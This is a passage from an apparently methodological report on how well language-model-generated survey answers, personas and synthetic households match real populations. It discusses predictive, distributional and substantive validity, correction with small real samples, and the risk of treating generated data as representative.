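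### Answers that vary in the wrong way

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether differences in a model's answers across languages reflect cultural differences. They asked GPT-4o mini how far actions such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each question ten times, using the languages in which the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had interviewed people, and compared the averages with those of real respondents.

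The answers varied by language, but the differences between countries did not match the real ones. Suppose people in three countries rate divorce at 2, 5 and 8 on average, while the model gives 6, 5 and 7 in their languages. The model puts the first two countries in the wrong order and shrinks the gap between the first and third from six points to one. In the terms used earlier, such data would lack substantive validity for a study of national differences.

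GPT-4o mini's answers were closest to real survey answers in English-speaking and Western European countries. Overall, it made rich Western countries look more similar to the rest of the world than they are, but this varied by topic.

| Topic | GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|
| Tax evasion, bribes, fare dodging, benefit fraud | Near-total condemnation in every language, stricter than people almost everywhere |
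| Divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia | Clustered around the averages of Western countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people in most non-Western countries |
| Political violence | More accepting than people, and more varied between countries than real answers |

The result in the first row probably comes from the further training that makes models helpful and well behaved, because very few developers want a chatbot that condones bribery. A model's answer may therefore reflect what its developers consider proper as well as what it has learned about people.

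The study's design explains some of the lost differences between countries. Vicario and colleagues did not name the country in the prompt, so the language was the only clue. Mexico and Colombia received practically the same score because both used Spanish, regardless of how much their people disagree. The study shows what someone gets by simply writing in Spanish, as the researchers intended, but a researcher who wanted Mexican answers would name Mexico in the prompt.

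### The missing minority

Most comparisons of values so far use national averages. Answers that vary too little can have the right average and still leave out people with unusual answers. Here are ten real and ten generated answers to the question about life satisfaction.

| | Answers | Average | Standard deviation | Share at 4 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 7 | 2.4 | 20% |
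| Generated | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | 1.0 | 0% |

The averages are identical, but two of the ten real people are deeply dissatisfied and nobody in the generated sample is. A government planning mental health services from the generated answers would conclude that it needed none.

In the 64-country study, Llama's predictions had nearly the same average as people's answers (6.95 versus 7.01) but varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.07 versus 2.28. GPT-4o mini's standard deviation was slightly closer to that of people's answers, at 1.27.

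Newer models have not solved the problem. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) repeated the exercise with six current models and 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's answers was 2.17, compared with 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and between 0.86 and 1.02 for the other five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' spread was therefore 24% to 60% too small.

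Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary somewhat less than people's real answers, as in the job forecasts of *HouseholdBench*, because the best single guess is the same for everyone with the same profile. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions also narrowed the spread. The instructions to the six models made narrowing more likely because they asked for the answer each person "would most likely" give. Gemini's wider spread could come partly from random error, so a wider spread is not always better.

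Although the models' predictions had a narrow spread, they preserved much of the pattern of which groups vary most. Among real people, satisfaction varies most in the lowest income group, where the standard deviation is 45% above the average for all groups. In Claude Sonnet 5's predictions, it was 58% above Claude's own average. All six models also predicted more variation among unemployed people than among employed people, as in the survey. The predictions could therefore help someone identify which groups vary most, but finding out by how much would require real data. The pattern was also less reliable for single countries. When Powdthavee ranked 65 countries by how strongly the spread falls with income, the correlations between the models' rankings and the real one ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

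### Personas built from measured values

Most personas are made up of traits such as age and job, which are weak predictors of what a person believes and don't always make a model's answers more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models eight such traits for American respondents and found no clear overall improvement over asking the same questions without a persona. The answers became less accurate for some small groups.

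In May 2026, Abels and colleagues instead built personas from people's measured values. Their method has two parts, and the first produces the answers.

1. They draw real respondents from the target country's sample in the World Values Survey.
2. They take each person's answers to ten questions about values, on matters such as religion, authority and self-expression.
3. A model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The instructions warn against implying too much. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not suggest that the person is conservative about everything.
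4. A second model receives the sentences and a new survey question. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each possible answer.
5. They average these probabilities over all the personas to estimate the country's answers.

They tested the method with 12 models on 35 other questions from the same survey. Nine of the ten countries and territories, including Sweden, Japan, Jordan and Ghana, had unusual values, and the tenth was the United Kingdom. The older kinds of prompt did well for the United Kingdom and much worse for countries that appear less often in training text. Value personas were more accurate for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains in those less-represented countries, including Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest further difference.

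Some of the gain may come from overlap, since the personas describe religious values and several test questions are about religion. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because value personas did better than naming the country on most of the questions.

The answers still varied much less than people's, which is why the method has a second part. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, so that less likely answers become more common. On a scale, however, this also drags the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues correct for that. If p is the model's probability for an answer with the value r on the scale, the new probability q is

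q ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β then tilts it back until the average is the same as before. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Here is an example on a four-point scale, with T = 2 and β = 0.246.

| Answer | Original | Higher temperature only | With the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 16% |
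| 3 | 80% | 54% | 57% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% | 18% |
| Average | 2.85 | 2.67 | 2.85 |

The average stays at 2.85, while the standard deviation rises from 0.57 to 0.82. The researchers chose T for each question using the real answers to all the other questions. The corrected answers varied about as much as people's did.

This correction improves distributional validity, but it adds minority answers by formula, without any information about who disagrees. In the example, the share answering 4 more than triples. If the real dissenters had all answered 1, the corrected distribution would have a better spread but would still mislead anyone interested in the minority.

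The method also needs survey data from the target population, both to build the personas and to set the temperature. It could estimate answers to a question that a survey in Ghana left out, but it could not be used in a country with no survey of values.

### 94% in Chile and 52% in Taiwan

Single-country tests can produce very different scores. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared synthetic respondents with 1,482 Chileans who were chosen at random and interviewed face to face in a 2024 survey. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94% of the respondents. On the state of the economy, 13 models matched only 44% to 55%.

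The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the three models have identical scores on all four of the study's measures, and they would get these same scores by giving every Chilean the same answer. One measure is precision, the share of a model's predictions of an answer that are correct, averaged across answers and weighted by how common each answer is. If 94% of people distrust parties and a model predicts distrust for everyone, its precision is 94% for distrust and zero for the other answers, so the weighted average is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.884. The published figure is 0.883, the same within rounding. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini show the same pattern for trust in Congress, where both are 89% correct.

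The survey offered four levels of trust, and 94% of Chileans are unlikely to have chosen the same one, so the researchers presumably merged some levels. The models correctly predicted that most Chileans distrust their parties, which is useful, but they identified none of the 6% who answered differently.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using a telephone survey that followed Taiwan's January 2024 elections. The researchers gave three models a person's answers to 28 questions and five traits, such as age and party, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. The prompt also stated how common each answer was among all respondents.

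| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on about 960 of the respondents | 58.3% |

The best method in *HouseholdBench* combined many decision trees, as a random forest does. Qwen3.5 beat always guessing the most common answer by 5.5 percentage points, while the three models in Chile did not beat that baseline on trust in parties. Measured against this baseline, the 52% in Taiwan was the better result.

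The scores differ mainly because of how much people disagree. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model can do well by always predicting it, but when people are divided, the model has to predict who gives which answer. The number of options also matters. Some of the Taiwanese questions had 11 options, and models did worst on one of these, about whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. They got 23% right on average, compared with 56% for the random forest.

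That question is also an exception to under-dispersion, because two of the three models' guesses varied more than people's answers did, even though the prompt contained the real distribution. The forest's score suggests many people chose the same number, probably the midpoint. Ku and colleagues think the models' safety training may have contributed to the poor result, but they consider the evidence weak. When they removed that training, one model did better on the question and another did worse.

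Answers to questions closely tied to party politics were the easiest to predict. The models correctly predicted 67% of answers about which party would do most for welfare, slightly more than the random forest. The answer is often obvious if the profile includes the person's party.

The difficulty of a test also depends on what researchers try to predict. Abels and colleagues predicted national averages, where errors about individuals can cancel out. Ku and colleagues tested predictive validity, which required predicting each person's answer correctly.

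### Attitudes and behaviour

Success in these tests does not show that a model can write accurate schedules. The survey questions are mostly about what people think and feel, while a household routine is what they do, and the two can differ widely. For example, a man may say that husbands and wives should share the housework and still leave nearly all of it to his wife.

A few of the questions concern behaviour, such as how often people attend religious services. But respondents answer from memory in rough categories, like "once a week" or "only on special holy days", so a model could match their answers without correctly predicting when the service takes place or who stays at home to cook. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on behaviour.

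Measured values may not help much in predicting schedules either. They clearly matter for questions about religion or divorce, but when a family eats probably depends more on working hours, school hours and daylight. A Swede and a Jordanian with very different values may both have to be at work by eight. To test whether personas based on measured values improve a model's accounts of daily life, researchers would need people who had both answered questions about their values and kept a time-use diary.

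## Checking generated data against its intended use

A generated sample can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues therefore tested the same generated answers separately for predictive, distributional and substantive validity. The best-performing model changed from one test to the next.

One study used a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI at work, which covered all 27 EU countries. Four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) received the profiles of real respondents aged 18 to 65, so the study did not test whether a model can produce a representative sample. Each profile listed traits such as country, age, occupation, trust in institutions and exposure to AI at work. The models answered the survey's questions on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers averaged the answers for each profile into three scores,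 with higher scores meaning a more favourable view of AI. The first score covers general attitudes, such as whether AI is good for society, the second covers AI's effects on work, and the third covers specific uses, such as choosing job applicants or firing people automatically.

### A measure for each kind of validity

In this table, y is a person's real answer, g is the generated answer for the same person, x is the person's traits, and N is the number of people.

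| Validity | Measure | Formula | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Typical error (root mean square error) | √[Σ(g − y)² / N] | 0 |
| Distributional | Mean bias | average of g − average of y | 0 |
| Distributional | Ratio of spreads | standard deviation of g / standard deviation of y | 1 |
| Distributional | Wasserstein distance | average gap between the two lists after sorting each from lowest to highest | 0 |
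| Substantive | Result of the planned analysis, A | A(g, x) compared with A(y, x) | The same result |

Substantive validity has no single formula because the analysis A can be anything a researcher plans to do with the data, such as comparing two countries or fitting a regression.

Suppose five men cook for 0, 0, 20, 40 and 90 minutes a day. One model estimates 30 minutes for each man, which is the correct average. Another produces the right five durations but assigns them to the wrong men.

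| | Minutes for each man | Typical error | Mean bias | Ratio of spreads | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0, 0, 20, 40, 90 | | | | |
| Same for everyone | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Right durations, wrong men | 40, 90, 0, 20, 0 | 61 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second model's answers are perfect for working out how many men never cook, although its typical error for each man is nearly twice the first model's.

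### Good averages, poor individual predictions

For comparison, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained four standard statistical methods on the real answers. They predicted each person's score with a version trained without that person's answers. A random forest performed best. The last row of the next table uses the published spreads to give the typical error from assigning everyone the real average.

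| Typical error | General attitudes | Effects on work | Specific uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gemini | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GPT | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Grok | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Real average for everyone | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Only Claude clearly beat the real average on the first two scores, and no language model beat it on the third. This baseline is demanding, since a researcher without a survey would not know the real average. The models' answers did reflect something about individuals, correlating with the real answers at between 0.29 and 0.40, compared with between 0.50 and 0.54 for the random forest.

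The distributional measures give a different ranking.

| | General: bias | General: ratio of spreads | General: Wasserstein | Uses: bias | Uses: ratio of spreads | Uses: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Claude | +0.07 | 0.54 | 0.22 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gemini | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| GPT | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.12 | −0.27 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
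| Grok | −0.18 | 1.33 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

GPT's answers on general attitudes show how a sample can pass one test and fail another. They predicted individuals less accurately than giving everyone the average would, but their distribution was the best of the five, with almost the right average and 85% of the real spread. The random forest predicted individuals best, but its predictions had less than half of the real spread.

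Low error and realistic spread conflict partly because of how mean square error is calculated. If generated answers have the same average and standard deviation (s) as the real ones, their mean square error is 2s²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two. Giving everyone the average real answer produces an error of s². Answers with a realistic spread therefore have a higher error than the average does unless r is above 0.5, and no language model got much past 0.40. Someone who chooses the model with the lowest error will tend to choose one whose answers vary too little.

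A wide spread doesn't guarantee quality either. Grok's answers about general attitudes varied a third more than people's and were also too negative. All four models' answers about specific uses were too negative, perhaps because people write about automated hiring and firing mostly to criticise them. Changing the temperature made little difference. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the standard deviation of GPT's answers about general attitudes only from 0.49 to 0.51.

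### Differences between countries and age groups

To test substantive validity, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues first calculated each country's average score separately for the real and the generated answers. They then correlated the two sets of 27 averages.

| | General attitudes | Effects on work | Specific uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
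| Grok | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.7 means that the generated averages account for about half of the real variation between countries. That might be enough for a rough map of where people view AI favorably, but it would put many countries in the wrong order. GPT had the most realistic distribution of general attitudes but was the worst at distinguishing between countries. The study has no matching figures for the random forest, because the researchers built the real country averages into its predictions.

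Correlations also don't measure the size of the differences between groups. The study reports these sizes for age and education groups but not for countries. The models mostly put the age and education groups in the right order, but often exaggerated the gaps between them. On effects at work, the averages of Claude's age groups varied more than twice as much as the real ones, while its individual answers varied only about half as much as people's. By a rough calculation, age would explain about 15 times as much of the variation in Claude's answers as in people's.

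Last, the researchers compared which traits matter most in the real and generated answers. They fitted a regression, removed one of 18 traits at a time, and ranked the traits by how much worse the predictions became. Every generated sample shared at least seven of its top ten traits with the real top ten, which is only modestly more than the average of 5.6 expected if both lists were drawn at random. The samples for general attitudes shared eight or nine. But exposure to AI at work ranked second for general attitudes in the real answers and between seventh and twelfth in the generated ones.

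### Three uses for a household schedule

The same tests would apply to generated schedules. Suppose a statistical office is considering them for three different jobs.

The first use is to replace a single missing diary. If a woman in the time-use survey loses her diary for Tuesday, the generated day has to match her actual day hour by hour. The office could test this by hiding diaries that other people returned, generating those days from the same kind of information, and counting how many time slots agree. It should compare that count with the count from a simple rule, such as filling each slot with the most common activity among similar people. Even if the model beats the rule, the office should be careful about replacing thousands of diaries this way, since the survey could make people's days look more alike than they are.

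The second job is to estimate national cooking time. Errors about individuals don't matter here if they cancel out, but the average and the mix of households that goes into it have to be right. For invented households, the office would have to take that mix from a census. If the office also wants to publish the share of people who never cook, it needs the whole distribution, so the model that gives every man 30 minutes is no longer acceptable.

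The third is to compare how much time fathers spend on childcare in two countries. In this invented example, the figures are minutes per day.

| | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| First model | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Second model | 66 | 64 | 2 |

The first model's estimates are 20 minutes too low in both countries, so the difference between them is right. The second model's overall average is exactly right, but its estimates miss nearly all of the difference. The first model is clearly better for comparing fathers in the two countries, provided that both countries count childcare in the same way, including when a father minds a child while cooking. But an office would need diaries from both countries to know that the model's error was the same in each, and with enough diaries it could compare the fathers directly.

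### Correcting a large generated sample with a small real one

An office with only a few diaries can use them to correct a model as well as to test it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine many model predictions with a small number of reliable measurements. The office would estimate cooking time as follows.

1. It takes the traits of many real people from a census, has a model predict each person's cooking time, and averages the predictions.
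2. It draws a random subsample from the same population and asks these people to keep diaries.
3. It has the model predict their cooking times too, without seeing the diaries.
4. It adds the average difference between diary and prediction in the subsample to the average from the first step.

With f for a prediction, y for a diary figure, N for the number of people in the large file and n for the number in the subsample, the estimate is

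estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first sum covers the large file and the second covers the subsample.

Suppose the predictions for 100,000 people average 70 minutes. In a subsample of 400, the diaries average 52 minutes and the predictions average 68, so the average difference is −16. The estimate is 70 − 16 = 54 minutes. This is two minutes more than the diaries alone would give, because the predictions average two minutes less for the subsample than for the population, which suggests that the subsample happened to include slightly too few people who cook a lot. The model's predictions are far too high, but subtracting the 16 minutes removes this error.

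For averages, survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Its 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √[variance of (y − f) / n + variance of f / N]

When N is very large, the second term is close to zero. The margin then depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person, whereas with diaries alone it depends on how much cooking times vary. If the predictions are on the right scale and explain a share R² of the variation in cooking times, the estimate is about as precise as one from n / (1 − R²) diaries without a model. In the example, suppose cooking times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes.

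| Predictions | Standard deviation of errors | Margin of error | Equivalent number of diaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | ±5.9 minutes | 400 |
| Weak (R² = 0.10) | 57 minutes | ±5.6 minutes | 444 |
| Good (R² = 0.36) | 48 minutes | ±4.7 minutes | 625 |
| Worse than none | 70 minutes | ±6.9 minutes | 294 |

The case in the last row can happen in practice, so *PPI++* (2023) introduces a tuned version that multiplies every prediction by a factor between 0 and 1. The researcher estimates this factor from the human answers. If it is 0, the model's predictions have no effect on the estimate.

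Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both versions with 100 human answers. One of their three questions, which asked Americans what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, is similar to a time-use diary. When the prompt contained only demographic and lifestyle traits, the average daily calories calculated from the generated answers were off by 88%. The plain correction reduced the error to 13%, but the estimate was only about as precise as one from 50 human answers alone. With tuning, the error fell to under 2%, and the estimate was as precise as one from about 106 human answers.

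Most of that improvement came from the 100 respondents, since a random sample gives an unbiased average without any model. The model added the equivalent of six more respondents. The best method for this question, which also described each person's past eating habits, added the equivalent of 14.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, ran a much larger test on 83 questions about health and opinions from two American surveys. They used the American Community Survey, with more than three million records, as their large file. Statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys improved estimates as much as adding 12% more respondents for the average health question and 7.5% more for the average opinion question. The best language models' gains were equivalent to 2.6% more respondents for health questions and 2.8% more for opinion questions.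 In a survey with 400 diaries, a gain of that size would equal about 11 extra diaries. For differences between women and men, the gains from language models were only 0.3% for health questions and 1.3% for opinion questions.

Language models are more useful for a question that no survey has asked, because they need no earlier answers. When Wei and Zhu had GPT-5-mini predict how people rate their own health, it did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. The gains also vary by question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys to predict which questions the model's answers will be hard to correct for, so that designers can collect more human answers to those questions.

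The method works only if the subsample and the large file represent the same population. If busy people decline to keep diaries, the correction will be biased too. If the large file contains invented families in equal numbers, as in the six-country dataset, the two averages of predictions describe different populations and the correction does not remove the error. Researchers cannot calculate a correction for a country with no diaries, and using a neighbour's would assume that the model makes the same mistakes in both countries.

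The correction also changes only the estimate. After the office arrives at 54 minutes, the 100,000 predictions are still 16 minutes too high on average, so anyone who uses the file for another purpose will have to make their own correction.

### Invented routines for home sensors

Some uses need neither a correction nor a representative sample. *AgentSense* (Leng, Thukral and colleagues, 2025) used invented routines to train software that recognises what someone is doing at home from motion, door and appliance sensors. Such software could help care for older people, but developers have few labelled recordings from real homes to train it on.

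GPT-4o mini generated 18 fictional people and their daily schedules. The prompt specified that the people should vary in age, job, health and lifestyle, but not how common each kind should be. It also required everyone to be alone at home. A simulator then ran these schedules in 22 virtual homes, producing 250 days of virtual sensor data.

Leng and colleagues trained the software first on this data and then on real recordings, and tested it on other recordings from the same homes. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare activities as much weight as common ones.

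| Real home | Accuracy, real data only | Accuracy, with generated data | F1, real data only | F1, with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | 91.0% | 93.2% | 64.0 | 72.2 |
| Milan | 90.1% | 92.0% | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| Cairo | 69.0% | 75.6% | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Kyoto7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 52.5 | 56.1 |
| Orange4Home | 82.4% | 85.2% | 21.6 | 41.8 |

These routines are not suitable as time-use statistics. One of the two sample days in the prompt has someone brushing their teeth for 41 minutes, and the other has a commute of more than three hours to 11 minutes of work. But the software only has to learn, for example, that movement in the kitchen followed by the fridge door opening probably means someone is preparing food. That holds regardless of how many people cook or for how long. Training on real recordings then adapts the software to a particular home, and testing on real recordings would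 show whether the invented days had made it worse.

On the Aruba home, varying the invented data helped, but more than half of the gain came without that variety. Data from one person, one day of the week and one virtual home raised the F1 score from 64.0 to 68.4. Using all 22 homes added 2.3 points, the other days of the week 0.3, and the other people 1.2. The main comparison is with no extra data, so it doesn't show whether a language model's routines work better than simple handwritten ones.

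The generated data still have to cover the situations in which the software will be used. Two of the real homes had two residents, but every simulated person was alone, and the researchers had to treat the couples' overlapping activities as one person's. Software for family homes would need some simulated families in its training data, but a developer could probably include as many families of five as people living alone without harm.

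## What happens when generated data are treated as a representative sample

Errors in generated survey answers can grow or shrink in later calculations. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) traced such errors in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*. They built synthetic populations of Colorado and Mississippi, some from a large American health survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, and others from answers that two language models generated to replace it.

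The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for records of individual adults in each state. Each record contained answers to 14 questions from the 2023 survey, including age, income, smoking and health insurance. The researchers requested a representative set and told the models to use any information they had about the survey, but included no figures or sample records in the prompt. The models wrote 75 records at a time until they matched the size of the real sample, 6,220 people in Colorado and 3,044 in Mississippi.

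### A Colorado where everyone has insurance

Both models got the main differences between the states right. The Coloradans they generated were better educated, richer, more active and healthier than the Mississippians, though slightly too healthy. So the models can do more than describe an average American. But the researchers chose these states because they differ so much, and two similar states would have been a harder test. The survey's results are also public, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the models have probably learned from some of them.

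Health insurance was the least accurate of the 14 variables. Gemini generated too many people with insurance through an employer, and GPT-4.1 generated too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Both generated far too few uninsured people, and GPT-4.1 generated none.

The researchers built the populations by fitting the records to real census figures on age, sex, race, income and education for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. They used iterative proportional fitting, which is closely related to the reweighting method that Jones and colleagues compared with GPT-4o in Newcastle. When the program copies a record into a tract, it also copies that record's other answers, such as those on smoking and insurance. The resulting populations had 4.4 million adults in Colorado and 2.2 million in Mississippi.

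The table gives Jensen–Shannon divergences from the real survey, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | Colorado, Gemini | Colorado, GPT | Mississippi, Gemini | Mississippi, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 variables, generated answers | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.046 |
| Average of 14 variables, population | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Insurance, generated answers | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.178 |
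| Insurance, population | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Body mass index, generated answers | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Body mass index, population | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.048 |

These numbers look small, but even large errors can produce small values on this measure. A dataset that omitted an entire group making up 10% of the population, and represented everyone else correctly, would have a divergence of only 0.05.

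The fitting helped most where the generated answers were worst. The incomes GPT-4.1 generated for Mississippi were far off, and correcting them with census figures also improved variables that the census figures don't cover, such as smoking. But the fitting made GPT-4.1's body mass index figures worse. Perhaps errors in different groups had cancelled out in the overall distribution until the fitting changed the mix of groups.

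Populations built from the real survey had an average divergence of 0.007, and no more than 0.002 for insurance. In Mississippi, however, both models' populations were closer than the survey-based ones to the real figures for education and flu vaccination.

Anderson and colleagues also checked the populations tract by tract. They correlated the share of people in fair or poor health, and the share who were insured, with outside estimates for the same tracts.

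| | Real survey | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health, Colorado | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Fair or poor health, Mississippi | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Insurance, Colorado | 0.59 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Insurance, Mississippi | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

For general health, the generated answers did about as well as the survey, and slightly better in Mississippi. They would be good enough to decide which districts a health department should visit first, but not how many nurses to send in Colorado, where both models left out some of the people in poor health.

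The models may contribute less to this success than they appear to. All three populations use the same census figures for who lives in each tract, so a model only has to predict that older and poorer people will report worse health. A map of income alone might have scored nearly as well, but the study doesn't include one.

The generated populations were close to useless for insurance. If nobody in GPT-4.1's Colorado population lacks insurance, the insured share should be 100% in every tract, and no correlation could be calculated. The published correlation presumably comes from a small leftover category, such as people whose insurance status is unknown. A state that used this population to decide where to put free clinics would conclude that it needed none. Reweighting can't fix this, because there are no uninsured people to weight more heavily.

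### 10,000 answers and a margin of one point

A large generated sample can make such errors look like firm findings. Suppose 40% of a country's households eat dinner after eight, but a model describing households there puts dinner after eight 48% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know the true share collects 10,000 generated answers and applies the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, where p is the share and n the number of answers:

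±1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With p = 0.48 and n = 10,000, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The next table assumes the result is exactly 48% each time.

| Generated answers | Margin of error (points) | Reported range | Includes the true 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 38.2 to 57.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 44.9 to 51.1% | No |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 47.0 to 49.0% | No |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 | 47.9 to 48.1% | No |

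The arithmetic is correct, but more answers only give a more precise estimate of the model's 48%, when the population's share is 40%. A random sample of 38 real households would also typically miss the true share by about eight points, since √(0.4 × 0.6 / 38) = 0.079. On this question, the 10,000 answers are therefore about as accurate as 38 interviews, and the researcher would need real interviews to learn that.

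Building a full population from generated data makes it more tempting to treat the data as a representative sample. In Colorado, 6,220 generated records became 4.4 million people, and the standard formula would give a share calculated from them a margin of error of about a twentieth of a percentage point. That margin would also be misleading for the population built from the real survey, which still rests on 6,220 interviews.

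Relationships between variables can look falsely precise too. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Bisbee and colleagues, in which 48% of the regression coefficients estimated from generated answers differed significantly from those from real answers. Of the coefficients that differed, a third had the opposite sign. Generating more respondents shrinks a coefficient's standard error even when its sign is wrong.

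Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, recommend telling readers that "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses". They wrote the report as a task force for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading professional body for American pollsters. They also advise against reporting the number of AI instances, because it depends on the software's setup and is a poor guide to quality. The example statement they provide doesn't quite follow this advice, since it opens with "500 synthetic responses".

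### What the energy data could be used for

Takrouri and colleagues suggest several uses for their six-country energy data, including urban planning, running the electricity grid, designing subsidies, teaching and research on energy poverty. In their impact statement, they write that no particular consequence needs highlighting, a stock phrase in machine-learning papers. But some of these uses could do harm if people treated the invented families as a representative sample of a country, and which errors matter depends on the use.

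For subsidies, the shares of household types matter most, while an error of an hour in dinner time would hardly matter. If Japan planned a payment for three-generation homes from a dataset that gives each of five types a fifth of the total, it would budget for 11 million of its 55 million households, when the official share of 3.1% means 1.7 million. The published sample families include nobody who lives alone, so the forecast cost of a payment for older people living alone would be zero. The amount of electricity matters as well. In the estimates for *WattCouncil*'s Irish homes in autumn, a person living alone uses about twice as much as a family of four, so payments based on the generated totals would favour the wrong household.

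For an electricity grid, a difference of an hour in when households use power matters a great deal, and so does variety among households. A utility needs to know how many homes reach peak demand at the same time, and near-identical schedules exaggerate that number. If it also wants to switch off heaters remotely during a shortage, it most needs to know about unusual homes, such as that of a night worker who sleeps through the day or someone who depends on an electric medical device. A language model that favours typical families will probably leave these homes out, so the utility may cut their power before it learns about them.

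A model trained on old text can mislead urban planners about how people live now. Buildings last for decades, so a plan should start from current households and allow for change. The model described a three-generation family for Japan, a household type that was five times as common in 1986 as in 2025. A city that took this as current would build large flats for families that have long since split into two or three small households.

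Takrouri and colleagues suggest using the data to teach cultural studies. Wrong shares do less damage in a classroom than in decisions about allocating money, but students will remember the families themselves. A student who learns about the United Arab Emirates from its two sample types, the husband with several wives and the family with a domestic worker, learns the country's best-known customs and little about an ordinary home there. This harms the people described even if every family in the file could exist.

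Research on energy poverty is the least suitable of these uses. Takrouri and colleagues list social and economic factors among the things they still hope to add, so the generated families can't yet be used to compare poor and rich households. The prompts also tie heating to the weather. Real families who can't afford heating often go without it, and their low consumption is the sign of their poverty. If the generated families turn on the heating whenever it is cold, every home will look adequately heated.

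Real respondents can show researchers that a question is wrong, as the caregivers in Malawi did when they answered "not long" instead of giving minutes. Invented households don't provide this check. A model asked how a family in rural Malawi uses its dishwasher may well give a time and a number of kilowatt-hours, even if the family would not have a dishwasher.

### Real surveys can miss by eight points too

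Surveys can be unreliable too. Suppose only 20% of the people in a random sample answer, as in Ishida's Japanese study, and 48% of them eat after eight, compared with 38% of those who didn't answer. The true share is then 0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 38 = 40%. The survey is off by eight points, as the model was, and its margin of error doesn't include this error either. Rothschild and colleagues also warn that respondents can have AI agents fill in questionnaires for them.

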